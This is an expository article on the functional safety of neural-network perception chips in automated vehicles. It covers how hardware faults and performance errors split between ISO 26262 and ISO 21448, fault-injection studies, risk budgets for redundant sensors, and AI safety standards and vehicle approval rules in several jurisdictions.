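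A delay is hard to classify when the chip meets its specification but the network takes too long in crowded scenes. If the engineers specified a deadline, missing it is a malfunction. If they didn't, the late output violates no requirement, and the gap in the specification falls under ISO 21448.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin. It assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and the effects of weather to ISO 21448. A fifth category, "synergistic" faults, often involves both standards. For example, a lidar whose laser has lost some power may still detect pedestrians on a clear day but miss them in fog.

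Ageing is harder to classify than this scheme implies. Possenti and colleagues list it as a hardware fault, while Abrecht and colleagues mention an ageing sensor as one reason the images a network receives may drift from its training data. Both descriptions can be correct for the same camera. Engineers can again use the specification to decide, if it states how much power a laser may lose before it counts as defective. If the loss is below that limit, ISO 21448 should cover the weaker signal as a normal operating condition, and the tests should include it.

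### Errors from faults and ordinary errors

Perception networks make mistakes all the time without hardware faults, so it is reasonable to ask whether the rare extra errors that faults cause matter. In *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues tested whether these errors differ in kind from ordinary ones. They used 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with 1,000 classes, and 13 trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller set with 100 classes.

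They sorted the classes into groups that a self-driving car should treat alike, such as people, large animals, two-wheelers and four-wheelers. Confusing two of these groups counted as safety-critical, and so did mistaking a member of one for a harmless object, such as a flower. Confusing a boy with a girl did not count, and neither did mistaking a flower for a boy, since this only makes the car overcautious. (As with other rankings that treat caution as safe, this leaves out phantom braking.)

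They then flipped single bits in the layers' outputs, injecting 3,000 faults on images each network classified correctly and 3,000 on images it already misclassified.

| Images | Critical share of ordinary errors | Critical share of label changes caused by faults |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 6% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 16% | 37% |

The first column of percentages follows from the ratios of 4.1 for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-100 that Laskar and colleagues report. An ordinary error usually confuses similar things, such as a bus and a pickup truck, but a flipped bit can make the network classify a man as a mushroom.

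The ImageNet figure is close to what random labels would produce. About 30% of the sampled images showed something from the safety-relevant groups, so if a fault replaced every label with a random one, at most about 30% of the changes could be critical. This suggests that when a fault changes a label, the new one is often almost random. The ratio of 4.1 also depends on the choice of images, because random labels would be critical far more often on a set that contained mostly road users.

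In *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults*, Rahman, Laskar and Li repeated the ImageNet comparison with three ways of grouping the classes. Critical errors made up 5% to 10% of the ordinary errors, depending on the network and the grouping, and 5% to 43% of the label changes caused by faults. They conclude that faults have the greater impact under every grouping. That holds on average, but the ranges overlap, so it may not hold for every network.

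Both papers describe the difference as a probability "up to 4 times" higher. This figure compares shares of wrong outputs and does not mean that faults cause critical errors more often. Between 96% and 99% of the injected faults did not change the label, and real faults are very rare.

A rough calculation shows how rarely these faults cause critical errors. Suppose a chip has 1,000 FIT of such faults and classifies ten images a second. It then has one fault per 36 billion images. If 2% of the faults change the label and a quarter of those changes are critical, faults cause one critical error in about 7 trillion images. Without any fault, the ImageNet classifiers made a critical error in roughly one image in 60. A perception network for a car has an easier task and should do far better, but even if it made a million times fewer critical errors, they would still outnumber those from faults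 by a factor of about 100,000.

So brief faults in intermediate values cause almost none of the wrong frames. The case for protecting the hardware depends on lasting faults, such as errors in stored weights, which Laskar and colleagues left out.

In their results, a fault changed the label about as often when the network was already wrong as when it was right. With ResNet-50, for example, 98.3% of the faults had no effect in either case. This is weak evidence about whether faults are more or less dangerous when an image is difficult and the network is unsure, because a network can be wrong and still confident. Sorting the images by confidence would be a better test.

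### Can the two risks have separate budgets?

Arithmetically, they can. The probability of violating a safety goal is

P(violation | no fault) + P(fault) × [P(violation | fault) − P(violation | no fault)].

The first term is the performance risk that ISO 21448 covers. The bracket is the safety criticality defined earlier, and multiplying it by the probability of a fault gives the additional risk from hardware faults. The two terms add up exactly, so a separate team could manage each.

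The bracket depends on how good the network is. If the developers retrain the network and it becomes less certain at dusk, the same chip becomes more dangerous, and the hardware team would have to repeat its tests even though the hardware had not changed.

Redundant sensors create a larger problem. Werling and colleagues calculate how often their system would fail to brake for a pedestrian. The system has camera, lidar and radar channels, and it brakes if at least two of them report an obstacle. In 1,000 encounters, one channel missed no pedestrians, another missed one and the third missed two. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate the miss probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the system fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

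If an undetected hardware fault stops the best of the three channels from detecting pedestrians, the car brakes only when both remaining channels detect the pedestrian. It then fails to brake in about 5 encounters in 1,000, about 450 times as often as before the fault. A hardware analysis that covers only faults would show no violation, because the other two channels can still trigger the brakes. A performance analysis would be based on three working channels, so neither analysis would include a failed channel combined with an ordinary miss.

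How much this matters depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. Suppose each channel has 1,000 FIT of blinding faults.

| How long a blinding fault lasts | Added failures per encounter |
|---|---|
| Half an hour on average, until the next restart | 6 in a billion |
| The rest of the car's 10,000-hour life | 6 in 100,000 |

In the first case, the addition is almost 2,000 times smaller than the ordinary failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000, and separate budgets are fine. In the second, it is more than five times larger than the ordinary rate. To keep the addition below a tenth of the ordinary rate, the average blinding fault would have to be found within about 90 hours. A self-test at every start would easily do this if it covers the fault. Separate budgets therefore seem acceptable if the manufacturer can show that silent faults in redundant channels do not last, and if it counts the remaining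 combinations somewhere.

### How BMW combined the two

The framework that Werling and colleagues describe for BMW's traffic-jam system goes further than most towards a single analysis. It begins with a limit for the whole system called a positive risk balance. For each level of injury, the system must satisfy

*k* × injury rate with the system < injury rate with human drivers,

where *k* is a safety factor greater than 1. In their illustrative figures, human drivers in comparable traffic cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The system's total over all hazardous scenarios must stay below that.

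The engineers have three options for each scenario. They can accept the risk, as with a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, which in the example happens six times in a billion hours. They can change the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes if the sensors cannot make them safe. Or they can write a safety requirement that applies whatever causes the dangerous behaviour, and design one system to meet it.

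For the performance errors, the engineers run planned experiments on a test track to find which conditions affect each sensor. They then simulate the scenario many times with random values for those conditions and for the sensor errors. In one example, the simulated risk was too high and depended mainly on the car's own speed. The engineers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, rather than shortening the time the sensors take to confirm an obstacle, which would have caused more false braking.

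Testing the channels separately also takes far less data. The estimate of 1.1 failures in 100,000 needed only 1,000 encounters, whereas testing the complete system as a black box would have taken about 100,000 successful stops. This reduction relies on the channels failing independently, but Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have trouble with stationary objects.

The random variables in this simulation describe only performance errors. The framework handles hardware faults separately, using the ISO 26262 methods. Werling and colleagues note that the standard does not require a calculation of random hardware failures for the partly blocked lane, which is rated ASIL B. In this example, they assume that monitoring detects component failures and triggers a handover or a safe stop, so a failure hardly ever coincides with the dangerous scenario. The calculation with the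 blinded channel supports this assumption for faults that the monitoring detects within hours, but not for those it misses.

The missing hardware term may not be small. An ASIL D goal permits up to 10 FIT, or 10 violations per billion hours. If one violation in ten were fatal, that would be one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human rate in the example. Ten such goals would together permit a death rate equal to the human rate, even if the network made no mistakes.

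The underlying difficulty, as Werling and colleagues point out, is that ISO 26262 applies the same implicit risk limit to every hazard, however many there are, whereas a positive risk balance concerns the sum. They estimate the implicit limit to be on the order of 2.5 × 10^−8 an hour, which is one twentieth of the lowest natural death rate of any age group (2 in 10,000 a year) spread over 400 hours of driving. They propose that a future standard should let manufacturers set the overall limit themselves and derive each ASIL from an explicit failure rate, as the general industrial standard IEC 61508 does. A manufacturer could then include hardware faults and performance errors in the same sum. Until then, it can still add the hardware term to its own total, since the FIT analysis provides most of the numbers for ASIL C and D.

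### Documents written for AI

Several newer documents deal with AI in safety functions. None of them is law, though regulations and supply contracts can refer to them.

| Document | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024 | Technical report, for all industries |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In draft in April 2026 | Technical specification, for all industries |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Publicly available specification, for road vehicles |
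| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Technical specification, for automated driving |
| UL 4600 | First edition 2020 | US standard, for autonomous products |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the most relevant standard for perception chips. It keeps the existing division between malfunctions and insufficiencies, adapting ISO 26262 for the first and extending ISO 21448 for the second. Its scope explicitly includes "random hardware errors of AI elements". However, according to its introduction, its own safety analysis focuses on insufficiencies, and hazard analysis is left to other standards.

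The introduction also explains that uses of AI vary too widely for the document to set detailed requirements on what makes a product safe enough. The manufacturer therefore has no fixed corruption probability to aim for, and has to build its own safety argument and defend its choice of fault model and test images. Werling and colleagues criticize the document for assuming that someone has already translated the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the network, which is the hardest step at Level 3, and for recommending the same methods whatever the ASIL.

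These gaps may narrow, since ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and plans to replace it with a full International Standard in several parts. The first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, covers definitions and concepts.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a cross-industry report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The lidar-based safety layer of Bansal and colleagues, which brakes when the network misses an obstacle, is an example of the second. The report also classifies AI technologies by how well existing standards fit them, and ISO 26262 is sufficient for those in Class I. A large perception network is unlikely to qualify, because nobody can specify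 its correct output for every image, but the chip that runs it can still follow ISO 26262.

TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's project page for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, engineers will use the specification alongside their industry's functional safety standards, so it will supplement ISO 26262 and not replace its hardware targets. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

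ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so it splits the coverage of hardware faults in neural networks among standards the same way ISO/PAS 8800 does.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle but sets no pass mark. It is the only document in Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison that addresses all five of the network weaknesses they examine, including slow processing. Hardware faults are not among the five, so the comparison does not show how well any of the documents deals with them. A safety case lets a manufacturer cover a dead sensor channel and an ordinary missed detection in one argument, which is awkward to do with separate ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses.

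### Approval under UN, EU and US rules

Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, and BMW's system had to meet it. The manufacturer must document its safety concept and show how the system responds to faults. The approval authority then simulates an internal fault in at least one unit by feeding the corresponding signals into the system. Because this test begins at the unit's output, it can show that the car stops safely after the perception computer reports an error, but not whether the computer would have detected a flipped weight.

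A draft UN regulation on automated driving systems covers more than lane keeping. It combines tests with a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

The EU regulates fully automated vehicles separately, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which also combines an assessment of the safety concept with tests. It gives an indicative limit of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation, or 100 deaths in a billion hours. This limit covers all causes, so deaths from hardware faults and from performance errors both count towards it. It is ten times the human rate in BMW's traffic-jam example, partly because it refers to transport in general and not to slow motorway traffic.

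Pavlitska and colleagues list the EU's AI Act among the rules that reduce the risks of neural networks in automated driving, because it requires robustness and human oversight for high-risk AI. The Act affects cars indirectly, since vehicles covered by type approval are exempt from most of its duties. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules.

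In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The federal standards do not require ISO 26262, so a car maker can sell a vehicle without showing the government a failure-rate analysis of its perception chip. Some states add conditions. California, for example, requires a permit to test or operate driverless cars on public roads. ISO 26262 and UL 4600 still matter because customers ask for them and courts may treat them as evidence of good engineering.

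### China's document review

China has made the functional safety documents themselves part of approval. 董 reports that the implementation of three mandatory national standards was approaching in November 2026:

- GB 39901-2025 for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles
- GB 47955-2026 for combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision
- GB 44721-2026 for automated driving systems.

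These standards have no clause about chips, but their mandatory annexes cover chips indirectly by requiring a review of the safety documents and evidence that the safety concept works. They also refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese functional safety series that corresponds to ISO 26262. Under that series, main processors, memories, sensor chips and power supplies typically have requirements from ASIL B to ASIL D.

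These documents used to be recommended and customary in the industry, but a car now needs them for approval, along with track tests and road tests. The chip maker Novosense expects the duty to continue after approval, because a change to a chip's design or a move to another production line could invalidate the safety argument for the whole vehicle. For a perception chip, a software update deserves the same attention, because retraining the network can change its corruption probability even when the chip is unchanged.

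### Why road tests cannot show what happens when a chip fails

Road tests show how a car handles traffic, and sometimes how it reacts when a component fails. They provide almost no evidence about faults inside a chip, mainly because such faults are so rare. The perception chip in the earlier invented example has 10,000 FIT of raw faults, 1% of which corrupt the output. In a 10,000-hour test programme, the chance of seeing even one corrupted output is about 0.1%.

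Showing on the road, with 95% confidence, that a system meets the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT would take about 300 million hours of driving without a violation, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove safety through road testing alone the "approval trap".

A longer test would not reveal latent faults, because a car with a broken error-correction circuit can drive normally throughout. If a car braked for no reason, engineers often could not tell whether a flipped bit or an ordinary network error was the cause, because reloading the weights removes the evidence.

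Fault injection avoids the wait, so it is a useful complement to the document review. A complete set of documents can still rest on an unrealistic fault model, so an approval authority that receives a coverage figure should ask which faults the engineers injected, at what level of the chip, on which images, and whether the car was moving.
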